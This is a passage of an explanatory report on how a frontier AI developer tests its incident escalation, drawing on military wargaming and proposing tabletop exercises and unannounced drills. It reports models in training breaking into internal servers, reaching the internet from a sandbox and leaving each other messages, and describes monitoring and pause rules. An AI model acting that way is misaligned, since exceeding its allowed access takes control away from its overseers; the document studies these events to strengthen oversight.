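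OpenAI makes two other commitments that are related to testing the plan but fall short of it. It says it may hold a retrospective after an incident, if needed, to record lessons and deal with unfinished repairs. This resembles an after-action report, except that it is optional and follows a real failure. OpenAI also promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months, taking account of changes in the law, new model abilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. This document review might show that the framework is out of date, but it is unlikely to show that staff have not read the plan.

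A short tabletop exercise would probably have exposed another problem in the summary. OpenAI has a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan, which may cover some of the incidents that the law requires it to report. If a model in training breaks into an internal server, that is both an AI safety incident, because a model did it, and a cybersecurity incident, because the server is under unauthorized control. The summary doesn't make clear which plan staff should follow or who is in charge. OpenAI faced this situation on 5 July and treated it purely as a security incident. It hasn't said publicly whether anyone used the AI safety plan that day.

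### What OpenAI promised after the break-ins

OpenAI's first commitments of August 2026 were about technical testing. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development. It expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

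OpenAI went further on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while staff strengthened and red teamed the research systems. OpenAI also plans to have its own models continuously attack the boundaries between those systems. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

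These costly measures are evidence that the company took the problem seriously. They also make it harder to attribute the absence of drills to cost, since a company willing to add a fifth to its computing bill for monitored work could presumably spend an afternoon testing how its staff respond when the monitor raises an alert.

A new rule requires staff to pause a run unless they can quickly rule out a severe alert, and it is an obvious candidate for testing. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams together, which should help because the safety and research teams are more likely than the security team to recognize odd behaviour by a model. But each team may assume that another is dealing with the alert. OpenAI could check whether this happens by sending a realistic false alarm, but it hasn't promised to.

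In September, OpenAI set out a process for publishing cases of model misbehaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can now flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other organizations, will take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details of any case.

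The deadlines are an improvement, since the earliest of the six incidents that Fried and Sabin describe had happened the previous October, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. But the deadlines apply only to cases that are "ready", and OpenAI decides when a case is ready, which could delay disclosure. An employee who thinks the public should know about an incident can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues decide otherwise, but the appeal is unlikely to help if the leaders want to keep the incident quiet. The promise also covers only what models did. If a drill showed that nobody answered a page, the process would not require OpenAI to publish that result.

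OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, sets out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. It admits that its own documentation is not yet as rigorous as that of aviation or nuclear power.

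*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language article by 卜, summarizes how the sign-off on a training run would work. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

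The veto is a considerable change, because under both versions of the Preparedness Framework the Safety Advisory Group could only advise. In 2025 OpenAI repeated that the leadership could decide without the group, which had no power to "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. thezvi had objected to an arrangement of this kind, and wanted four separate groups to approve any risky release, each with an emergency stop button. thezvi compared the arrangement to the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise against the launch but had no veto. OpenAI's new rule, however, gives a veto to individual executives rather than to people in the engineers' position.

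The dissenting report is the nearest thing in these documents to a red team for the company's own decisions. Challenging the safety case's argument is useful, but the process can fail in other ways. The dissenter may share a manager with the people who wrote the safety case, or may have learned from experience that long lists of objections are unwelcome. OpenAI could test this by planting a serious error in a safety case and seeing whether the dissenter finds it and whether the reviewers then stop the run. The summary includes no such test. In September, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected them to change.

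According to 卜, OpenAI also intends to publish the conclusions of its investigations into serious incidents, along with the operational improvements it makes. This is the closest the company has come to promising a public account of how its procedures performed. But that account would come only after a real failure, while an exercise is supposed to find the fault before one happens.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the latest addition, a central system announced in November that tracks the work models are doing across the company's research computers and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI built it to stop output even if the system itself fails. This should fix the problem OpenAI had in July, when it found one more version of the models running days after staff had reported a complete shutdown. But the 35 seconds start from the decision to intervene, and OpenAI began stopping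 the runs hours after its last alert and weeks after an alert in June. If most of that time went on understanding the problem and deciding what to do, a faster shutdown would have saved little of it.

In August OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, and in late September it was still working on a framework to formalize the new practices. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December, so the version that removed the drills is still in force.

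### OpenAI's promises for each procedure

The table sets out OpenAI's published commitments on each of the four procedures. Some entries come from guidelines that the company was still introducing.

| Procedure | What OpenAI says it has | What it says it will test, and who does it | What it says it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Encryption, logging, and approval by more than one person | Security controls, through red teaming, penetration tests and audits, by staff and outsiders | Summaries of security findings, repairs and key measures |
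| Evaluation sign-off | Review by the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by the leadership; under the new guidelines, a veto for each senior reviewer | The argument for each training run, through a dissenting report by a member of another team | Its reasons for releasing a major model |
| Incident escalation | The AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and pages to three teams | Possibly, whether staff act on a monitor's warnings; no exercise of the plan | Model incidents, some within six or 12 business days, and the findings of serious investigations |
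| Whistleblowing channel | A Raising Concerns Policy open to any employee | Nothing | Nothing about how the channel performs |

OpenAI tests most in areas where the security industry already sells tests. A company can hire penetration testers quickly, and customers recognize the certificate. There is no equivalent market for testing whether a vice-president will accept bad news, so there are fewer commitments to test that kind of behavior.

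Even the row on model weights is less complete than it looks. In 2025 OpenAI promised adversarial testing of its "corporate, research, and product systems". A tester could attack all of those systems without trying to deceive staff, for example by calling the help desk and pretending to be a locked-out researcher. The promise to summarize security findings for the public sets no date and lets OpenAI choose what to include.

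OpenAI promises to track and investigate whistleblower reports that it has broken its own framework, and to correct any problem it confirms. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, which should make broken promises easier to notice. None of the published commitments would show whether a report against a senior manager would get a fair hearing.

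Outside scoring of safety frameworks can't fill these gaps, because the scorers work from the same published text. An assessor who gave points for promising drills would have given them to OpenAI in 2024 whether or not it held any. The assessor would rightly have removed those points in 2025, even if the company's readiness hadn't changed.

### What the law requires

The European Union's rules go furthest on testing. Its AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose the most serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to having security measures and checking them, including by red teaming. The chapter doesn't seem to require them to rehearse their response to a safety incident.

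OpenAI's promises follow much the same pattern. OpenAI groups its security measures under headings that closely follow those in the Code, including "insider threats" and "security assurance", and lists its promise of red teaming and penetration tests under "security assurance". OpenAI was red teaming its systems before the Code existed, so it is hard to be sure which came first. Still, in its governance framework, OpenAI promises tests only where the Code asks for them.

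The Code also sets deadlines for a first report to the authorities, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights. It has 10 days to report a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

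California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that includes how it secures unreleased model weights, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it makes sure staff follow these processes. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't require the developer to exercise its incident response or test its anonymous reporting channel.

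SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Making voluntary promises enforceable is mostly good, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the promises few and vague. For example, skipping a year's exercise can break the law if the developer wrote "we will exercise our incident plan every year," but not if it wrote only "we maintain an incident plan."

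OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under the California law and describes it as designed to meet baseline legal requirements. It puts practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI brought the drills back, it would probably put them there too, and it isn't clear that California could then penalize the company for failing to hold them. The two frameworks aren't completely separate, because the governance framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release.

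Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to a November 2026 summary by The Paypers, a trade publication. Illinois's SB 315 will add a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as the first in any American state.

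Reporting deadlines put some pressure on escalation, since a company can't report within 72 hours if the news takes a week to reach its lawyers. But none of these deadlines covers the period before a company understands what has happened, which an exercise could shorten. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in a day after finding the evidence. It would have had little trouble meeting the deadlines if all these rules had applied, even though it had failed to act on its own warnings since May.

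The Illinois audits look more promising, but auditors generally check a company against its own policies and the law. If a developer has promised a yearly exercise, the auditor can ask for the after-action report and check whether the company fixed the problems, but if it has promised only to maintain a plan, the auditor can confirm only that the plan exists. Legislators could close this gap by using the ECB's rules for testing banks as a model. A similar law could require AI developers to exercise their incident plans at least once every three years and keep the findings for the auditor.

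## What can be learned from military wargaming?

A developer that wants to exercise its own procedures can draw on two centuries of military experience in testing plans against simulated enemies. The Prussian army adopted wargaming in the 1820s, and other countries copied it. Armed forces have since learned a good deal about how to run a game in which the other side fights back, and about what can ruin one.

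### How a wargame works

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) uses a definition of wargaming from the ministry's *Red Teaming Guide* that centres on the players' decisions. Under this definition, a computer simulation of a battle is a wargame only if people make the decisions.

A game starts with a sponsor, who has a problem to solve and sets the game's purpose. The ministry repeats Francis McHugh's 1966 advice to aim a game mainly at giving commanders practice or mainly at giving them information for a decision. A game built for one purpose will usually serve the other to some extent. But a designer who wants people to practise something has to make sure it comes up, and the more the designer arranges, the less people can learn from the game about what would have happened anyway.

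The designers then write a scenario and divide the players into groups called cells. Blue plays the home side, red plays its opponent, and other cells may represent neutral governments, criminals or aid agencies. The exercise controllers are separate from all the cells.

Ideally, each cell knows only what it would know in reality. During the Second World War, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit had the players commanding convoy escorts view the game through a screen that hid most of it, and didn't show them the U-boats' tracks. By playing out night attacks this way, the unit correctly concluded that the U-boats were slipping among the merchant ships and using them as cover, rather than firing from outside the convoy.

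Wargames are often played in turns, each representing anything from a few seconds to several years. The players decide what to do, the controllers work out what happens, and each cell learns only what it would have found out in the real situation. The next turn starts from that outcome, so a player who ignores a warning in the second turn may spend the fifth dealing with the results.

After the game, the players and controllers go over what happened and why. The ministry advises them to log lessons during play, because people forget many of them by the end.

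### Who decides what happens

If the red team attacks a server and the blue team replies that the server is well protected, somebody has to decide who wins. Wargamers call this adjudication, and the ministry puts it ahead of every other choice in a game's design.

In free adjudication, umpires decide outcomes from their own experience. In rigid adjudication, they apply rules and data that the designers set in advance, often with dice or a computer to add chance. In semi-rigid adjudication, umpires start from the rules but can overrule them. In consensual adjudication, players and umpires agree on the outcome.

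Rigid rules suit questions for which there is data, such as how many missiles get through. There is no such data on how often a vice-president gives way to a worried safety researcher, so a game about a developer's procedures would have to rely heavily on the umpires' judgement. The ministry warns that umpires can become the dominant player. An umpire may also nudge every result towards the average, in which case the players never see what happens when they are unlucky.

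The seminar game is the common form of wargame most like a meeting. A small group of experts discusses a situation, makes decisions and then hears the consequences, which an umpire usually decides. A matrix game is more formal. A player announces an action and gives several specific reasons why it would work, the other players can argue why it wouldn't, and the umpire decides the result after a short debate. Players can try anything they can argue for, so matrix games suit opponents who don't follow a rulebook, such as spies.

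### One turn of a matrix game

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants a developer's model weights. One player runs the service. The developer's real heads of security and research play themselves, and each turn stands for two weeks.

The service's player tells the umpire privately that the service will recruit an engineer on the storage systems team by offering well-paid consulting work through a front company. The player argues that this would work because the engineer has debts, has just missed a promotion, and has friends who innocently do similar consulting. Another expert argues the developer's side, because the head of security, who would do so in an open game, would learn of the plot. The expert points out that the developer requires staff to declare outside work, and that the engineer attended a talk on this exact trick in the spring.

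Under one simple set of rules, a player rolls two dice, adds one for each convincing reason and subtracts one for each convincing objection. The action succeeds if the total is seven or more. The umpire accepts all three reasons and both objections, so the service needs to roll at least six, a 72% chance. It rolls a five, and the umpire rules that the engineer turns the work down after one meeting, is embarrassed about having gone, and tells only a teammate.

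The developer's players now learn that someone on the storage team has heard a rumour about an odd job offer. The umpire asks who that person would tell. The head of security names the reporting line for suspicious approaches. The head of research thinks most people would tell their manager, if they told anyone. Neither is sure whether anyone can suspend an engineer's access because of a rumour, or whether doing so would stop the next person from speaking up. While they argue, the two weeks run out, and the service begins approaching a second engineer.

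In a few minutes, the game has revealed a disagreement that the company can settle the same afternoon. But it has not shown that such an approach has a 72% chance of working. The figure would have been 92% if the umpire had rejected both objections, and 58% if there had been one more good objection.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The United States military held the most notorious modern wargame in the summer of 2002. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the largest joint experiment the country had conducted, with more than 13,500 personnel, and says it combined live troops with computer simulation. Congress had ordered it, and it cost $250 million. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept in which American forces would use superior information to win quickly.

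The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the opposing force, which most people took to represent Iraq or Iran. According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, picked Van Riper for being devious and publicly promised that the opposing force could win.

After the American side sent an ultimatum demanding surrender, Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and decided to strike first. To avoid interception, his force sent sensitive orders by courier, and its airfields used signals such as flashing lights instead of radio. When the American fleet came within range, Van Riper's force fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the ships. According to Zenko, the attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft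 carrier, in five or ten minutes.

Kernan had the controllers refloat the fleet because real troops were waiting at bases across the United States to practise a landing, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a press briefing held a month after the exercise, Kernan also gave reasons to discount the attack. The real ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions, so the virtual fleet was within sight of the enemy's shore instead of over the horizon. The controllers had also switched off some of the ships' virtual defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic.

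In his own account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) reports that a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience recalculated the losses after learning that the virtual ships couldn't shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. Removing every hit from those missiles saved one cruiser. The recalculation didn't correct for the missiles launched from shore or the fleet's odd position, so the attack was probably still easier than a real one would have been.

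The controllers' next decisions are harder to defend. They changed the rules for fighting at night three times in three days, and one version let only the American side start a battle. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders to his chief of staff. The controllers made the opposing force turn on air-defence radars so that the Americans could find and destroy them. When the Americans couldn't find the enemy commander in the simulation, the controllers supplied a location every day until the commander's scheduled death on 9 August. They also had the defenders of two of the four islands surrender, because the American side couldn't assemble enough force to take them all.

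Van Riper concluded that the outcome had been certain by 31 July, and that the command could present the event only as a training exercise. Kernan replied that Van Riper had misunderstood its purpose. In Kernan's view, it was an experiment with new headquarters and planning methods, and the opposing force had to stay within limits so that the command could try them all in the time available. He denied that anyone had decided the result beforehand, but regretted having used the words "free play".

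Joint Forces Command's full report, which Zenko quotes, largely settles the factual dispute in Van Riper's favour. It acknowledges that the controllers constrained the opposing force "to the point where the end state was scripted" and that this ensured an American victory. The report took years to become public, and Van Riper's account took longer. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group, requested his account in 2013 and received a partly declassified copy eleven years later.

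The exercise still produced some sound findings. The Defense Science Board (2003), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, was impressed that a small team of specialists had quickly turned an ordinary headquarters into one that could run a joint operation. It was less persuaded that the exercise had revealed much about "effects-based operations", one of the main ideas under test. This makes sense, because the enemy's freedom to win matters much more when testing a theory for beating it than when testing whether staff can share plans over a network. The board also complained that the command had mixed up what happened in the exercise with its own opinions about it.

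Zenko thinks the usual account is too favorable to Van Riper, who arrived convinced that the new concepts were dangerous. He also thinks the exercise was worthwhile. The defeated American commander, B. B. Bell, called it a "eureka" moment and later directed the creation of at least 20 red teams.

Restarting the game was reasonable. If a red team steals a developer's weights in the first ten minutes of an all-day exercise, the controllers should reset it and use the rest of the day. The serious mistake was treating the scripted part as a test of the concepts after the unscripted part had gone so badly. A developer can avoid this by recording the first result before restarting and reporting it as the result of the exercise.

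### What a game can establish

Wargames are good at revealing the assumptions in a plan, because players have to carry it out one step at a time. In 1905 Major General Grierson of the British Army ran a five-month game about a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 were in operation by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. A developer whose incident plan includes the words "revoke all credentials" might similarly discover that this takes longer than expected if an opposing player keeps asking how many have been revoked so far.

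Wargames can uncover moves that nobody had considered. In 1902 and 1903, two Russian captains played out a naval war with Japan and reported that Japan's best opening would be a surprise attack on the Russian fleet at anchor. Japan did this at Port Arthur in February 1904. The admiral who had umpired the game seems to have ignored the report.

The UK Ministry of Defence says a game can show only that something is plausible, not that it is probable, because players make different choices when they face the same situation twice and luck affects the outcome. The ministry's success stories also deserve some skepticism. It published them to revive wargaming in the British forces, so it would be unlikely to include a game in which players predicted a war that never happened.

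The records of Millennium Challenge show how much a wargame's outcome depends on the umpires. Zenko writes that the attack sank 19 ships, but the controllers ruled that it had destroyed four, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, they had worked backwards from the fewest ships that the American side needed to carry on. In the previous year's exercise, the controllers told Van Riper that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of the opposing force's buried missiles, although the American commander had never known where they were. The command then reported to Congress that the exercise supported its ideas.

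The UK Ministry of Defence, however, cites a 2005 article by K. C. Green as evidence that people playing the parties to a conflict forecast its outcome better than a single expert or game theory does. If that is right, a move that several groups of players choose independently deserves to be taken seriously. But this evidence concerns the outcomes of particular conflicts. A developer also wants to know how often its on-call staff will stop a run when they should, and a game can't provide that figure.

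Repeating a game with different players and assumptions makes its findings firmer, as one of the ministry's few business examples shows. At the end of the Cold War, FMC Corporation, which made armoured vehicles, commissioned a wargame about merging with a division of General Dynamics. The players couldn't reach a deal and concluded that a different company would be a better partner. FMC's forceful chief, who had been discussing the merger for over two years, ordered them to think again. They replayed the game several times with different assumptions and got the same answer. The chief eventually gave in and asked why nobody had said the merger was such a dumb idea. One employee replied that it was because the idea had been the chief's.

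The game was supposed to test a merger, but it also revealed that senior staff had let a bad plan run for two years rather than contradict their boss. A developer would most want to find this weakness before its own senior staff sign off a safety evaluation. It is only an anecdote, and the employee spoke up after the boss had conceded. Still, the players reached an unwelcome answer and kept to it, which they apparently hadn't managed in ordinary meetings.

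### Wargames about AI

The best-known wargames about AI mostly simulate rivalry between countries and companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game first developed in 2018. Players act as four or more governments or technology companies, such as China, the United States, Google and Baidu, in something like a race to build advanced AI. The paper's insights come from the game's three senior facilitators, whom a specialist questioned in a structured way about what they had learned from running it.

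This is a sensible way to collect impressions from people who have watched many players, but it isn't independent evidence, because the facilitators helped create the events they learned from. Intelligence Rising also has two purposes, to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and McHugh's advice about choosing one applies here. If players of a game meant to raise awareness of catastrophe often end up in one, it is hard to know how much of that came from their decisions and how much from the design.

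RAND, an American research organization, has run exercises on advanced AI, and the AI Futures Project has turned *AI 2027*, its scenario about a race to superhuman AI, into a tabletop game. Both also focus mainly on what governments and rival developers would do.

Games on this scale have to simplify what happens inside a company. A player who speaks for a whole developer can stop a training run by announcing it. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the problem was communication between the people who had seen the warnings and the people who could act on them, which a game can't reproduce when one player represents the whole company. To test that communication, the designers would have to split the company into several cells, give the on-call engineer, the head of security and the chief executive different information, and let messages between them arrive late or not at all.

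No published wargame seems to test a frontier AI developer as an organization. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes exercises that simulate a stolen model or a compromised training process, but presents them as work still to be done. Developers may well have run such games in private.

### What a developer can borrow

The first lesson is to use an opponent who is trying to win. Zenko reports that when Van Riper complained about the restrictions, Kernan answered that the real enemy would never have behaved like that. A developer's executives will be tempted to say the same, so the opponent needs written permission in advance to do things the executives consider unfair. A spy is the obvious role, but for evaluation sign-off or escalation, the most useful opponent may be a colleague with a good reason to want a different answer, such as a head of product with an imminent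 launch.

The people who would make the decisions in a real emergency should also make them in the game. If a deputy plays the chief executive, the company learns only what the deputy thinks the chief executive would do. Executives should take part even when they are busy. Admiral Max Horton took the Royal Navy's wargaming course himself while commanding the defence of the Atlantic convoys.

Umpires should not report to anyone whose procedure is being tested, and they should record the reasons for each ruling. Mouat (2025), who runs the British military's wargaming school, warns umpires about players who judge a game good because they won or bad because they lost.

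A developer doesn't need an exercise as large as Millennium Challenge. An exercise with thousands of troops on standby is very hard to stop when it goes wrong. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends that most games be cheap, frequent and small, so that people can try something, see it fail and try again soon afterwards. The Defense Science Board wanted smaller and more frequent experiments for much the same reason.

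Other military practices are harder to apply at AI developers. The ministry wants games to be safe places to fail, and warns that too much assessment makes players cautious. That safety is difficult to provide in a company where a junior researcher may have to contradict a manager who decides on promotions, and more difficult still if a regulator will read the findings. Using invented names and swapped roles would help, but the game would no longer test the real decision-makers.

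Military umpires can also draw on long experience of real fleets and armies, but nobody has comparable experience of AI models that misbehave. If a player had argued in 2025 that models in training would leave each other messages in a service for downloading software, an umpire might well have ruled it too far-fetched. A developer should therefore seat someone who studies strange model behaviour next to the umpire, and let that person overrule any claim that something could never happen.

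## How can a tabletop exercise or drill test incident escalation?

To test incident escalation, exercise controllers invent a warning, give it to the person who would notice it first, and track where it goes. Players in a tabletop exercise say where they would send the warning, while players in a drill have to send it. Unlike a wargame, neither exercise needs an opponent, because a company can lose a warning without an enemy being involved.

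Two US government guides explain how to build such an exercise. Grance and colleagues wrote theirs for computer emergencies inside a single organization, so it suits a developer well. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) covers all kinds of emergencies and gives more guidance on measuring the response and following up on fixes.

### Designing a tabletop exercise

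The designers should start with a specific, measurable and time-limited objective. In HSEEP's example, a city's staff must receive, write and send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of first hearing about it. A developer's version might be: "Within 60 minutes of the first sign that a model has reached the internet without permission, someone with the authority to stop the run either stops it or records evidence that the alert is false." Even choosing the time limit helps, because without one the company can't judge whether a response was too slow.

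The scenario should be short. Grance and colleagues warn that players spend their time picking apart a long, detailed scenario. The controllers need more detail than the players, so they also write a "ground truth" document of facts that must stay the same throughout. If two players separately ask which website the model reached, they should get the same answer.

For each inject, the controllers write down the time, sender, recipient, means of delivery and exact words. HSEEP adds the expected response and the objective it serves. The expected response is probably the most useful entry, because it makes the designers decide in advance what a good response is. If they can't agree on one, they have found a fault before the exercise starts. The controllers can also keep a contingency inject to use only if the players miss something important. It keeps the exercise moving, but the observers should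 record that the players needed it.

At least one person besides the facilitator takes notes. The planners normally don't play, because they know the scenario. Grance and colleagues suggest exercising senior and operational staff separately at first, then together. The joint session matters most for escalation, because warnings often fail to get from one group to the other. The separate sessions let the facilitator ask both groups who can stop a run and compare their answers before the executives can correct the engineers.

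### A worked example

Dunmore, an invented developer, plans to release a model on Thursday. On Tuesday afternoon, the model is taking a programming test in an environment that should have no internet access. A contractor who checks the logs for broken tasks sees that the model has downloaded a page from a public website. The manager responsible for evaluations has just left on an eleven-hour flight. Dunmore's rules require on-call staff to pause a run within 30 minutes of a severe alert unless they can show that the alert is false.

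Only the controllers know that the model has found a flaw in the server that supplies software packages, that four other runs are using the same route, and that a researcher filed a ticket about similar behaviour 19 days ago. The ticket is still in the research team's queue, marked "interesting, low priority". The facilitator will reveal it only if a player proposes a search that would include that queue.

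| Time | Inject | Decision it forces | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | The contractor receives the log line showing the download | Whether to report it, and to whom | The contractor can't name a channel open to contractors, or would mention it tomorrow |
| 16:25 | The on-call engineer receives a severe alert, with a note that eleven similar alerts this month were false | Whether to close the alert or investigate | The engineer closes it without checking what the model downloaded |
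| 16:40 | An automatic reply says that the evaluations manager is in the air until 03:00 | Whether anyone needs the manager's approval | Players wait for the manager, or can't agree on who may act |
| 16:50 | The head of product says that a pause would delay Thursday's release, and asks whether the run can finish overnight | Whether to stop the run | The run continues although nobody has shown that the alert is false |
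| 17:05 | A log from a different run shows the same website | How much to stop, and whom to tell | Players stop one run and can't say how they would find the others |
| 17:20 | Contingency inject, if nobody has looked for earlier reports: a researcher says "didn't this happen last month?" | Where to search | Players needed the prompt, or search only the security team's records |

The scenario includes eleven false alerts because OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after the alert of June 2026. The engineer could reasonably guess that the twelfth alert is false too, so they fail only if they don't check it. The head of product's message arrives five minutes before the 30-minute limit, when the engineer is most likely to welcome a reason to wait.

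Dunmore should also run a version in which the alert is false, and the players must find the evidence that it is false, record it and let the run continue. Otherwise staff will learn that the right answer in an exercise is always to stop, and a company that stops its runs for every odd log line will soon abandon the rule.

### Scoring the response

Four measures cover most of what matters about escalation:

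- Time to notice runs from the first sign in the logs until a person recognizes a possible problem.
- Time to reach authority runs from then until someone who can stop the run, and knows it, has the facts. A voicemail doesn't count.
- Time to stop runs from the first sign until the last affected process ends, which may be well after somebody gives the order.
- The last measure is whether staff found the earlier report, and whether they needed a prompt.

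Players in a tabletop can only estimate how long each step would take, so the exercise can't measure the three times. Their estimates are still worth recording because a drill can later show how far off they were.

A tabletop exercise can measure whether players agree on who may stop a run. Before anyone speaks, the facilitator could ask each player to write down who is allowed to stop this run tonight. Suppose Dunmore's nine players give five different answers, and only two write the correct one, "the on-call engineer". The company then has a clear finding within the first ten minutes. Writing first also stops people from waiting to hear what the most senior person thinks. Grance and colleagues recommend seating players away from their teammates for a similar reason.

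After the exercise, evaluators following HSEEP reconstruct who did what and when before they look for causes. A group that starts with causes will often blame the engineer for carelessness before anyone has noticed that the engineer couldn't tell from the alert what the model had downloaded.

### From tabletop to unannounced drill

Three weeks later, Dunmore's controllers run the same scenario as an unannounced drill to test the 30-minute rule.

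Dunmore's rule is modelled on OpenAI's, which leaves open some questions that a drill could settle. OpenAI expects the three teams it pages to pause the activity, but doesn't name a person who must give the order. The teams have to "conclusively determine" that an alert is false, but OpenAI doesn't say what counts as conclusive. An engineer might reasonably think that eleven earlier false alarms come close to conclusive evidence. A response could also meet OpenAI's separate time limits for alerting and pausing and still leave the model running for an hour.

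The drill needs a run that staff can safely stop, so the controllers start a decoy. It looks like an ordinary evaluation in Dunmore's scheduling software but only replays a recorded log into the monitoring system. No model is running, and stopping the decoy destroys nobody's work. Nineteen days earlier, the controllers put an invented ticket in the research team's queue. The evaluations manager has agreed to be unreachable, and the head of product, who knows about the drill, will phone the on-call engineer at minute 25.

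The results, which are as invented as the company, might look like this:

| Minutes after the page | What players said in the tabletop | What happened in the drill |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens the alert | 2 | 11: the first engineer's phone was on silent, so the system paged a backup after 10 minutes |
| Someone who knows they may pause the run has the facts | 5 | 34: the backup understood the alert by minute 15 but went looking for a senior person to decide |
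| Someone orders the pause | 28 | 41 |
| The last process stops | 28 | 63: the scheduling software restarted the run twice |
| Staff find the earlier ticket | Yes, after a prompt | No |

The order to pause came 11 minutes late, and the run continued for another 22 minutes. Nobody in the tabletop had mentioned automatic restarts, because the engineers who built them weren't in the room and everyone else assumed a paused run stays paused. Discussion is a poor way to find this kind of fault, since the players can only report what they believe about the system.

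The backup engineer hadn't attended the tabletop but had read the rule and could probably have recited it in a meeting. The engineer still delayed, because with a real page on the screen and the head of product on the phone, they wanted someone else to make the decision. The drill also showed that people on the security and research teams had opened the alert within 20 minutes but didn't act on it, each assuming that the safety team was dealing with it.

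This drill starts with the page, so it doesn't test whether the contractor would report the log line. In a separate drill, the controllers could put the log line among the contractor's ordinary work and time how long the contractor takes to report it. This would take little effort, and contractors are a likely weak point because they may not have accounts on the system where employees report problems.

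Release pressure is hard to fake because staff know the real launch calendar and would recognize an invented deadline. Dunmore could hold the drill two days before a real release, but a mistake that close to launch would do more damage. The week of a minor release is probably the best compromise.

### Safety rules for a live drill

The standard guides mostly assume that players know they are in an exercise. Under HSEEP, players receive a briefing beforehand, and exercise messages are labeled as such. An unannounced drill has neither protection, so the controllers have to replace them.

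The first rule of a drill is to create no real hazard. A drill about a model reaching the internet should use recorded logs. Controllers should never open a test environment, switch off a monitor or give a model new access to make the scenario convincing.

A real emergency can happen during a drill, so while Dunmore's on-call staff are chasing a decoy, somebody else who knows about the drill has to watch for genuine alerts. HSEEP calls for a safety controller where an exercise could be dangerous, and for a plan to halt, postpone or cancel it. Grance and colleagues make the exercise director responsible for ending the exercise at once if a real emergency occurs. At Dunmore, the director could do this with a code phrase that all staff learn when they join the on-call rota.

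The controllers also need to limit the effects of a good response outside the drill. A player who sees the second log might sensibly order every run of the model halted, including real ones worth millions of dollars. The controllers should be ready to step in then, record the order as a correct decision and explain that this is a drill. They should do the same if someone starts to call a regulator, a customer or the police. This ends the test early for that player, but the observers have already learned what they needed to know.

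Staff should know in advance that unannounced drills will happen, though not when, and should get a full explanation on the day of each drill. The written findings should leave out names. HSEEP tells evaluators to observe without attributing actions to individuals, and this matters more when people didn't choose to take part. If the backup engineer gets a bad performance review because of a drill, other engineers will avoid being on call.

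Even with these rules, an engineer who has been through two or three drills may mistake a real alert for another drill and respond half-heartedly. Dunmore should tell staff to treat every page as real until a controller says otherwise, and hold drills rarely enough that this stays the sensible assumption.

### Repairs and retests

Under HSEEP, the participants meet to discuss a draft of the after-action report, set a deadline for each fix, and track each fix until it is complete. Someone should also check that fixes from earlier exercises have worked.

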